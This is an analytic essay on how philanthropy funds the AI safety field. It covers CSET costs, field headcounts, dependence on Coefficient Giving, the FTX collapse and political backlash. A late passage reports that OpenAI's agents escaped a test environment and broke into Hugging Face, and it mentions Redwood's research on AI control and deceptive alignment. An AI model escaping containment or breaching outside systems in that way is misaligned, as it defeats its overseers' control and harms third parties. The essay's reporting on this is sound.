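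The 2017 guide has no dated result after nine years, partly because a reader who takes a job shows up only in the employer's records. CSET would be the natural example of a recruited founder, but it already has a row in the table. Resolution is a poor substitute because it isn't clear that Coefficient Giving recruited its founder.

None of the six examples is a known failure, so the intervals show at best how long a successful attempt takes. One fairly safe conclusion is that hiring experienced people or placing them in existing offices gets results quickly, while training newcomers takes years.

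### What a year of work at CSET cost

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET total $101.92 million for 2019 to 2025. Estimating the cost per staff-year (one person working full time for a year) requires assuming a headcount for each year. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives 63 full-time staff, and the centre had just over 50 in August 2021. A plausible series is 20 in 2019, 40 in 2020, 50 in 2021, 57 in 2022, 63 in 2023, and 60 in both 2024 and 2025. This adds up to 350 staff-years, an average headcount of 50.

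$101.92 million ÷ 350 = about $291,000 per staff-year

With an average headcount of 40 the figure would be $364,000, and with 60 it would be $243,000.

The calculation leaves out money from other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant record, for instance, shows $2 million over two years from November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Judging by the ranges published in CSET's report for 2023, the listed donors other than Open Philanthropy had given between $4.8 million and $22.4 million in total. Adding those sums raises the cost to between $305,000 and $355,000.

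Other omissions have the opposite effect. CSET also paid for outside research grants, translations, datasets, student assistants and visiting fellows, none of which count as full-time staff, and it may not have spent all the money by the end of 2025. The figure also gives every year of staff time equal weight, whether or not officials used the work.

GovAI's costs are similar. Dividing each year's spending by the midpoint of that year's headcount gives $243,000 per staff-year for 2024 and $340,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure includes the cost of fitting out a London office.

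Fellowships and career profiles have no comparable figure because they mostly bring people into jobs that someone else pays for. Bringing someone into the field usually costs much less than employing them, so a funder that pays only for training leaves the larger cost to the graduates' employers. The middle estimate for MATS, $88,000 per added entrant, would pay for less than four months of a CSET employee's time. Even the highest estimate, $1.3 million, would pay for only about four and a half years.

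### How many people work in the field

Stephen McAleese has published two counts of the field, both in full-time equivalents. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) counted people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, excluding work on problems such as bias and self-driving car safety. He went through organisations one by one, using staff pages where he could, then asking employees, counting publication authors and checking LinkedIn. McAleese (2025) repeated the count with a longer list of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

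| Date | Technical | Non-technical | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | Not given | Not given | Estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | 50 | Not given | Not given | Figure in a Vox article |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 | McAleese's first count |
| March 2024 | Not given | Not given | 580 | Extrapolation from the first count |
| September 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 | McAleese's second count |
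| 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1,400 | Extrapolation from both counts |

The rounded totals are very uncertain. In 2022 McAleese estimated 99 to 558 technical staff and 41 to 203 others. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) combined his count with two others, one of which ranged from 125 to 1,848 technical staff. In a reply to the forum post *What happened to the 'only 400 people'* number, McAleese got the 2024 figure simply by assuming growth of 28% a year. The 1,400 for 2026 is the figure Marcus Abramovitch used in his argument about grantmakers.

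Readers disagreed about whom to count as AI safety staff. In 2022 one wrote that CSET wasn't focused on AI safety and that well under ten of its people were. McAleese kept his estimate of ten after finding that about half of the centre's publications that year concerned AI governance. In 2025 he put the number at 20, about a third of CSET's staff. If a third is the right share for the whole period, each safety-focused staff-year at CSET cost about $870,000. Judging CSET by that figure would be harsh, since Open Philanthropy also wanted policymakers to have good technical advice in general.

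The count of AI company staff is probably too low. McAleese's 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese said he had inferred the numbers mainly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and could have missed people who work on safety only some of the time.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" made a similar objection in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The grantmaker thought McAleese had undercounted staff at AI companies, missed academics doing relevant work, and used an odd model, and so didn't trust estimates built on his numbers. McAleese himself suspected that the field had grown faster in academia than in new organisations linked to effective altruism.

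The 2025 version of the model uses each organisation's current headcount for every year since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety staff at DeepMind in 2010. McAleese agreed with a reader that this made his estimate of about 50 for 2015 too high. It also understates growth. His fitted curve for technical staff rises by 21% a year, whereas going from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If the pattern held, the true number of technical staff in 2025 would be 50–100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his assumptions about how they grew, which explains at least some of the revision.

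The field has clearly grown several times over since 2020, but the counts are too rough to give a more exact figure. If they miss many people at companies and universities, they also overstate the share of the field that philanthropists fund.

### Would the people have come anyway?

Growth after 2022 had several causes besides grants. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in 2023, and AI companies kept hiring. Funders can try to separate these causes by looking at when growth happened, comparing funded gaps with similar unfunded ones, and asking people why they joined the field.

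#### Timing

Founding dates are most useful as evidence about technical research. Of the 69 technical organisations and research groups on McAleese's 2025 list, 23 began in 2021 or 2022 and 25 in 2023 or 2024. ChatGPT cannot have prompted the founding of those 23, apart from any that started in the last weeks of 2022. Of the 45 non-technical organisations, which work on governance, advocacy and similar subjects, 6 began in 2021 or 2022 and 18 in 2023 or 2024. This increase fits the view that ChatGPT and government interest drew people into governance.

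These dates are limited evidence because McAleese guessed some of the founding years for university groups and his list includes few organisations that closed. The dates can rule out ChatGPT as the cause of the early growth, but they can't show that grants caused it, because other possible causes may have increased along with funding. In 2022 McAleese gave increased funding from effective altruists as one reason to expect further growth, alongside growing interest as AI advanced and research becoming easier as systems came closer to the ones people worried about.

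Governments and large AI companies account for about 170 of the roughly 740 people added to the field between 2022 and 2025 in McAleese's counts, or a little under a quarter. In 2022 he counted 75 people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI and none in government institutes. In 2025 he counted 110 at those three companies and Meta, and 135 at the British and American institutes and the European AI Office. Most of the measured growth was in nonprofits, universities and smaller companies. If cb is right about the undercounting, the companies' share is larger than in his counts.

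#### Unfunded gaps

Luke Muehlhauser's list from December 2025 is some evidence that demand did not fill gaps without grants. Three years after ChatGPT, he still named several areas with no significant project. But he had an interest in pointing this out, because his team recruits founders for such gaps. The gaps may also have stayed empty because the work is unusually hard, which would have put off both funders and founders.

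Other evidence suggests that policy institutions would have appeared without the AI safety funders. The AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI all began between 2017 and 2019, around the same time as GovAI and CSET. They are an imperfect comparison because McAleese's list does not give their funders and they work on a wider range of subjects. Still, CSET and GovAI were part of a broader rise in interest in AI policy well before ChatGPT.

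One reader of McAleese's 2025 post estimated that the number of people advancing AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than either of McAleese's growth rates for technical safety. If so, the general boom in AI could account for all the growth in technical safety, and funders at most kept the field from falling further behind. But companies can fund capabilities research out of expected profits, while much safety research has no such source of money, so safety might have grown even more slowly without grants.

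#### Asking the people involved

Many people who answered the surveys by 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy credited funded programmes, but most of them had already succeeded. The answers also provide little evidence about ChatGPT's influence, because even those from 2023 mostly reflect earlier influences.

Accounts of single decisions show more clearly how a funder makes a difference. 80,000 Hours describes how Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, suggested a fellowship to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. The institute had already considered starting one, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead. Another grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation.

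At the institute, the grant seems to have turned an existing idea into a programme that would perhaps have come later without it. The researcher might otherwise never have left the corporate job. Both accounts come from the funders' side, and neither the institute nor the researcher has said what they would have done otherwise.

#### Trained people before the demand

The best argument for the early institutions is that they had trained people ready when government demand suddenly rose. CSET briefed congressional and executive officials in early 2023. That May, the first report of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, drew heavily on CSET's research and highlighted its recommendations on immigration. CSET's Dewey Murdick testified to the House in June and the Senate in September, and CSET specialist Huey-Meei Chang joined one of the closed forums on AI that senators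 held that year. A centre founded in 2023 could not have done all this in its first year unless it had hired people with the same experience.

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about the government institutes. They needed specialists willing to turn down better-paid company jobs and, it says, often found them among people trained on grants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks the benefits of early work compound especially strongly in AI safety. MATS has grown so much since its first cohort that it would have far fewer graduates by now if it had started two or three years later.

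The opposing argument is that these people would have been trained or recruited elsewhere once there was demand for them. The British institute had about 75 staff two years after it opened, by McAleese's count, and the European AI Office had 50 within about a year. Governments can hire quickly once they decide to, and many economists, engineers and civil servants could have learned the subject on the job. The commission that heard from Toner and Ding in 2019 found knowledgeable witnesses even though CSET was only months old.

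The two sides disagree mainly about how long demand takes to produce experienced people. If CSET's analysts would all have been doing similar work from the start of 2023 without its grants, the grants added only the 167 staff-years before that date, at about $610,000 each. If it would have taken until the end of 2024 to train or find equivalent people, the grants added 290 staff-years at about $351,000 each. Both figures assume that nobody would have paid for the same work before 2023. They also leave out any lasting effect on policy, which could be worth more than the staff time.

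A delay of two years or more seems more likely than none. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, employers were still telling MATS that they couldn't find enough senior people. Jobs had multiplied faster than people able to supervise others. Early grants deserve some credit for the experienced people who did exist, but a decade of funding had evidently produced too few.

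## Dependence on one funder

CSET and GovAI both got roughly four-fifths of their known early money from Open Philanthropy. These large grants let both hire quickly, but also tied dozens of jobs to the judgement of one organisation and the fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money that went to AI safety in 2025, on the figures in a public tally of the field's funders from the summer of 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

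| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

Coefficient Giving expects to give two and a half times as much in 2026, but its share falls because other funders are growing faster. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, made no grants in this field in 2025.

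Many of these numbers are guesses. The Longview figure for 2026 doubles its growth in the first half of the year, and the one for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, includes its giving to animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 leaves out grants it doesn't publish. The tally also counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

A second estimate suggests that 72% is too high. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI in 2024, about as much as the tally's total for 2025, when the largest funders were giving more. Either the tally misses some donors or Coefficient Giving defined the field more broadly. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million, Coefficient Giving's share was 53%.

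The 2026 figure could be too high or too low. Alexander Berger expects Coefficient Giving to give away $2 billion this year across all causes, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. About half will go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The remaining $1 billion has to cover biosecurity, farm animals and much else as well as AI. But Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and security in August alone. Its share will be 51% if it gives $800 million to AI this year, and 66% if it gives $1.5 billion.

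Coefficient Giving probably supplies between half and three-quarters of the money. Some of the rest comes from Longview, which isn't independent of Coefficient Giving either, since it received early support from it.

### What dependence does to a grantee

An organisation that gets 80% of a $5 million budget from one funder has to find $4 million elsewhere if a single grantmaker there decides not to renew its grant. All the other funders in the tally gave about $154 million in total in 2025, and they had presumably promised most of it to other organisations. Even a very good grantmaker may be wrong, since few decisions in this field come with clear evidence.

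Dependence also affects what an organisation proposes. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Smaller funders and individuals can defer in the same way. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum knew several people who had used Open Philanthropy's budget split as a guide to spending their own money or time. That budget partly reflected what Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to support, so those people were copying the two donors' preferences as well as Open Philanthropy's research.

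Donors can also assume that somebody else is paying. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, wanted Open Philanthropy to help pay for Lightspeed Grants, a system through which several donors could distribute money, but it declined. Habryka thought its staff could reasonably believe that Jaan Tallinn, a smaller funder who already backed the project, was better placed to fund it. It is harder to document small donors staying away because they think Coefficient Giving has a project covered, but Moskovitz believed that his expansion into more and more areas had something to do with other funders' loss of interest.

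A dominant funder's mistakes also go uncorrected for longer. When Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its technical safety grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, was already making grants in that area. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later said it was glad the smaller fund had done so.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, opened that February. It planned to give at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022).

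The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their letter, the team said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to (Reynolds, 2022).

How badly this hurt a grantee depended on what other income it had. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from a different Bankman-Fried charity, which put the instalments for 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would pay for the work from other sources. Some university researchers never received the money the Future Fund had promised, while others tried to return grants before anyone ordered them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. A bankruptcy court can force recipients to return money so that it goes to creditors, so even grantees with cash in the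 bank couldn't be sure it was safe to spend.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse affected its grantees. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wrote that the organisation would now have many more applicants and would have to fund a smaller proportion of them. It also had less to give, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, though it kept its existing promises and still made urgent grants. Karnofsky hoped the pause would last about a month, but it lasted more than two and a half months, until 30 January 2023.

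When the pause ended, Open Philanthropy had a stricter standard, and its staff checked their grants from the previous 18 months in these areas against it. By value, about 40% would clearly have passed, another 30% would have passed only under certain conditions, such as needing little time to investigate, and the remaining 30% would have failed. FTX was only one reason for the change. Open Philanthropy's own assets had also shrunk, and the number of projects was rising anyway.

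Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022), it said it would judge them by the same standard as everyone else, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It turned down a reader's suggestion that it guarantee to cover any clawbacks. Another reader pointed out that such a guarantee could backfire, because creditors are more likely to sue someone who can pay.

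Forum readers disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should rescue. One argued that an extra dollar should do unusually large amounts of good after such a sudden loss, because the projects, the people and the vetting hadn't changed. He suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those. Another replied that FTX's approval didn't make a project worth keeping, and preferred three-month grants to help people wind down and move on.

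It is unclear how much of the lost money anyone replaced. Five months after the call, a reader asked how many grants it had produced, and nobody answered in that discussion. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to career changers left without funding, less than half a percent of the $160 million the Future Fund had awarded. It may have supported other affected projects through its ordinary grants. A few smaller efforts appeared within days, including an emergency fund, a crowdfunding appeal and a job-matching service. By December, readers were asking why the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which also supported projects in this community, seemed to have stopped paying approved grants.

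The episode is strong evidence that relying on one donor's wealth is dangerous, but weaker evidence that adding a second donor solves the problem. Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening". But the new donor's money came from one company, which failed within months, when Moskovitz's own assets had already fallen.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, though financially healthy, announced that it would stop funding several sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It kept every major programme and expected to continue increasing its giving. It said that it had expanded too fast and that each new area took time and energy from its leaders. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

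Neither organisation published a list of the areas. In the comments on Berger's forum post about the change, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a reader listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures did not plan to fund digital minds. Habryka added his own organisation, which worked on AI safety but, he said, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

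Habryka thought Good Ventures had in effect drawn up a blacklist of methods and associations. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, and that a more precise approach had failed because he couldn't predict from a first impression which grants he would later regret. He had come to feel responsible for everything he funded, including the time and stress of defending it. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community around LessWrong, even if supporting it did good on balance. He acknowledged that his decisions had unintentionally made some people afraid to speak or to try unusual work.

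The disagreement is partly about which work has value, but the concentration of funding made its effects worse. Good Ventures supplied most of the field's money, so a small change in its budget had a large effect on people working in the areas it left. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work, lost funding for studies of farmed insects, shrimp and wild animals. The decision also affected grants outside the excluded areas. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention.

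Other donors eventually took over funding some of the work. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, committed to paying for Rethink Priorities' insect research until the end of 2026. By then Longview had a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic was also supporting work on the welfare of AI systems. In October 2025, after about 16 months, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again. It would also consider, case by case, more proposals on AI policy from right-of-centre groups and on long-run strategy. By 2026 Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Habryka had announced.

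When Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024, it gave affected grantees notice, which FTX's grantees never got, and the sums were much smaller than FTX's. Areas needing so little money could find new donors within a year or two. Nobody could replace Good Ventures that quickly in the rest of the field, so the 2024 withdrawal was a mild test of the field's dependence on one funder.

### Caps, matches and advice to other donors

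Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk" in June 2024 and said that Open Philanthropy would put more effort into helping other donors. A simpler remedy for grantees was to limit how much they would accept from any one source.

A limit on one funder's share can leave an organisation short of money. An organisation that won't take more than half its income from Good Ventures can accept only one dollar from it for each dollar it raises elsewhere. If it needs $10 million and has $2 million from other donors, it can take $2 million from Good Ventures and must manage on $4 million, or break its rule. Across the field, if every grantee had kept to this limit in 2025, Coefficient Giving could have granted at most about $154 million of its $400 million. On the estimates for 2026, it could grant $780 million of $1 billion. The rule is becoming easier to follow, but only because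 other donors are expected to give much more.

In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser listed reasons why an organisation his team rated highly could still be short of money. One was that it might be trying to diversify its funding, and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". An organisation that tries to depend less on its main funder can therefore end up smaller than that funder would like.

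Such limits make outside donations more attractive. Coefficient Giving describes an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor lets the grantee take about a dollar more from Good Ventures, and it has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches. These matches shift money towards the chosen grantee but don't necessarily add to the field's total, because Good Ventures could have spent its dollar on another AI grant. Coefficient Giving claims that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It made this claim while trying to recruit donors and published no calculation to support it. Outside money could plausibly be more valuable in policy work, where the source of funding affects how people receive the advice. A group that advises European governments, for example, benefits from having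 European donors.

Coefficient Giving advises other donors, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, Tuna told Stanford PACS. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reported a surprising degree of early success with this work, though much of it was outside AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on the organisation's recommendation, mostly to global health. In AI safety, its partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors by October 2025.

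When Coefficient Giving advises donors other than Good Ventures, grantees depend less on one fortune, and the new money can pay for work that Good Ventures won't fund. But if the same staff recommend the grants, an organisation they misjudge may lose its chance of funding from 20 donors instead of one. Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which choose grants independently. Those referrals do more to protect grantees from a bad decision.

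Some readers of Berger's post proposed that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which could fund unusual work without asking permission. Moskovitz had suggested this himself, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that the decisions were no longer his. In San Francisco, he said, people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because he had given a group a grant for unrelated work years earlier. An endowment would protect the grantees, since nobody could withdraw the money, but it would do little for the donor's reputation. Moskovitz left the idea open in case other routes to plurality failed.

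### A second funder of the same size

A 2026 proposal went further, arguing that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large, and that new wealth from AI companies offered a rare chance to build a second funder of that size. Its author runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a global health fund, so he would benefit from a wider market for grantmaking.

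His test for excessive concentration was whether anyone could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left. Counting funders isn't enough, since ten small ones can't replace a very large one. He also doubted that a single organisation could spend the new money well, or that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving from one year to the next. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had already more than doubled its giving by September 2026, though half of the 2026 total is the allocation to GiveWell's charities, which takes much less staff time than starting new AI organisations.

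There are serious arguments for concentrating funding in one organisation. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and sees private information about its grantees that a new foundation would lack. Grantees can apply once instead of explaining the same plan to several funders, and one funder can't accidentally pay for the same work twice. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a second large organisation might hire them from the first without adding to the field's capacity. A reader of Berger's post added that one careful funder can refuse projects that would embarrass everyone else, and thought that FTX's rapid spending had done lasting harm by funding such projects.

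The last point is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs support from only the most optimistic one. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project, the chance that it gets money is 19% with two funders and 79% with fifteen. But a second funder can also support good projects that the first would miss. If each independently has a 50% chance of recognising a good but unusual proposal, adding the second raises the proposal's chance of funding from 50% to 75%.

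The proposal predicted fewer than fifteen large funders, and suggested that they could avoid most mistakes by comparing notes. This would help, but funders who confer will tend to agree, and a project that one has rejected will find it harder to persuade another. They would do best to share facts, such as a grantee's record or current funding, and make their decisions separately. Similarly, after Muehlhauser explained why some good grantees were short of money, a reader suggested to him that it would be very useful if Coefficient Giving told the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant.

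The case for a second large funder seems stronger than the case against it, mainly because the FTX collapse and the 2024 withdrawal did harm that better grantmaking at Open Philanthropy could not have prevented. A couple of funders a third as large would provide much of the benefit, since they could take over funding for an important grantee, even if not for the whole field. Longview may already be that large in 2026.

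### Wealth from AI companies

The money for a second funder would probably come from the companies whose systems the field studies. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, worked out how much there could be, using the companies' valuations in May:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, then worth $850 billion, which comes to about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders own roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion.
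- Anthropic's employees account for about $60 billion, much of it shares they have set aside for charity under a matching scheme.

The total is about $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it a year, they will give about $37 billion, or four times what the Gates Foundation spends. If the valuations doubled and donors spent 15%, they would give more than $100 billion a year.

The rate of spending is the weakest assumption. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year. Much of the employees' money will also sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that American funds of this kind hold over $300 billion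 and pay out about a quarter of it each year, and criticises their incentives for favouring delay. Ransohoff used a similar figure to argue that 10% was cautious. The payout rate supports her argument better than Fortune's criticism, but it describes existing donors, and people who have just become extremely rich may take years to decide what they want to fund.

Only part of the money will go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much by subtracting stock that donors can't yet sell, then money they don't pay out, then money they give to other causes. No one knows what share of the donations will go to AI safety. If it were a tenth, the field would get $3.7 billion a year on Ransohoff's assumptions and about $440 million on Allardice's. The first figure is twice the field's expected total for 2026, and the second is less than half of what Coefficient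 Giving alone expects to spend on AI.

Berger thinks a 10% rate isn't crazy, but in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* he warned that everything depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. This is a particular problem for organisations that examine those companies. TNW argued that independent scrutiny of advanced AI would come to depend on AI firms' share prices, so a crash would cut the budget for checking AI just as the need for it grew.

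If both companies lost half their value, Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion at the same rate of spending, and probably further if donors became cautious, as Open Philanthropy did when it raised its standards after Meta's shares fell in 2022. Whether the need for scrutiny would grow at the same time depends on the cause of the crash. If investors lost faith because AI had stopped improving, there would be less to watch. If the cause was an accident or a price war between companies whose systems were still becoming more powerful, the watchdogs would lose money when they were most useful. Donors could weaken the link between the companies' value and the watchdogs' funding by selling their shares after the companies go public and investing the money elsewhere.

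In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. METR tests AI systems, and Redwood develops ways to keep them under control even if they try to get around their restrictions. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers.

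Redwood could do this partly because Coefficient Giving awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025 for research on AI control and on systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Berger told Smith that such organisations "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy, that governments move too slowly to do the job, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He was defending his own grants, but no company or agency seems to have been paying for comparable work at Redwood's scale when Open Philanthropy first supported it.

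The grant came mainly from a Facebook fortune, so Redwood's ability to pay its staff did not depend on OpenAI's valuation. Redwood did need OpenAI's permission to enter the building, which a company can refuse to any watchdog, however well funded. Redwood's next award, made in 2026, runs out in 2028. By then its possible donors will include many people whose wealth is in OpenAI and Anthropic shares, and Coefficient Giving will probably be advising some of them.

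## Political backlash, shared assumptions and staff moving to AI companies

A field with one main funder is easy to attack, because discrediting the funder casts doubt on every grantee. Few politicians had reason to care who paid for AI policy work until ChatGPT appeared and Congress began to consider AI laws. Within a year, journalists were investigating where the money came from.

### Funded fellows in Congress

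On 13 October 2023 Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. The forum post *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles* places it in a series he wrote about AI safety groups and effective altruism. Lazzaro (2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

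Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on the subject, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments.

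The critics Bordelon quoted feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Many of his sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, though it was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Nobody disputes the placements, but they don't show that the fear was justified. Supporting it would take evidence such as an office dropping a rule on present harms on a fellow's advice, and Lazzaro gives no such case.

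Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute, answered the charge in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the fellowship independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it. Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. Fellows and their hosts choose what the fellows work on. He mentioned fellows who had studied how to audit AI tools for equity, and one who had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, but they show that some fellows work on current problems.

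Horizon's rules stop donors from giving orders but have little effect on who applies. A programme that finds candidates through the field's own courses and career guides will attract people who share the field's worries, even if nobody screens for opinions. Zwetsloot also gave the best argument for making the arrangement temporary, which is that fellowships are too small to meet the need and government should have this expertise permanently in-house. If Congress paid for its own technical staff, the conflict of interest would disappear.

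A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, came closer to linking fellows with a policy. Horizon's profiles described one fellow's work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another's research on export controls at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

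Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. His criticism fits Blumenthal's fellow better than most other fellows, since Horizon's early money came mainly from a foundation. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays disputing apocalyptic arguments about AI.

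A week after Bordelon's article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new think tanks had appeared within months, most of them with links to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. The Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. But some groups that worried about advanced AI had found money elsewhere. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with anonymous donors from technology and finance.

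### Attacks from the right

In 2023, critics usually complained that the funders served AI companies by distracting Congress from the companies' present harms. By 2025, Republicans close to the technology industry were complaining that the same funders were hurting those companies. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI's existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

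The sum is plausible. Open Philanthropy had spent over $330 million on harms from future AI by October 2023, according to Matsakis, and its giving grew quickly afterwards. But much of the giving paid for technical research, including $157 million in 2025, so the total is a poor guide to how much anyone spent on persuading the public.

Sacks argued that the persuasion had worked, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what American donors caused. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors stress. He gave no figures. A survey asking people what they fear about AI would test Sacks's claim better than one asking whether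 its benefits outweigh its harms.

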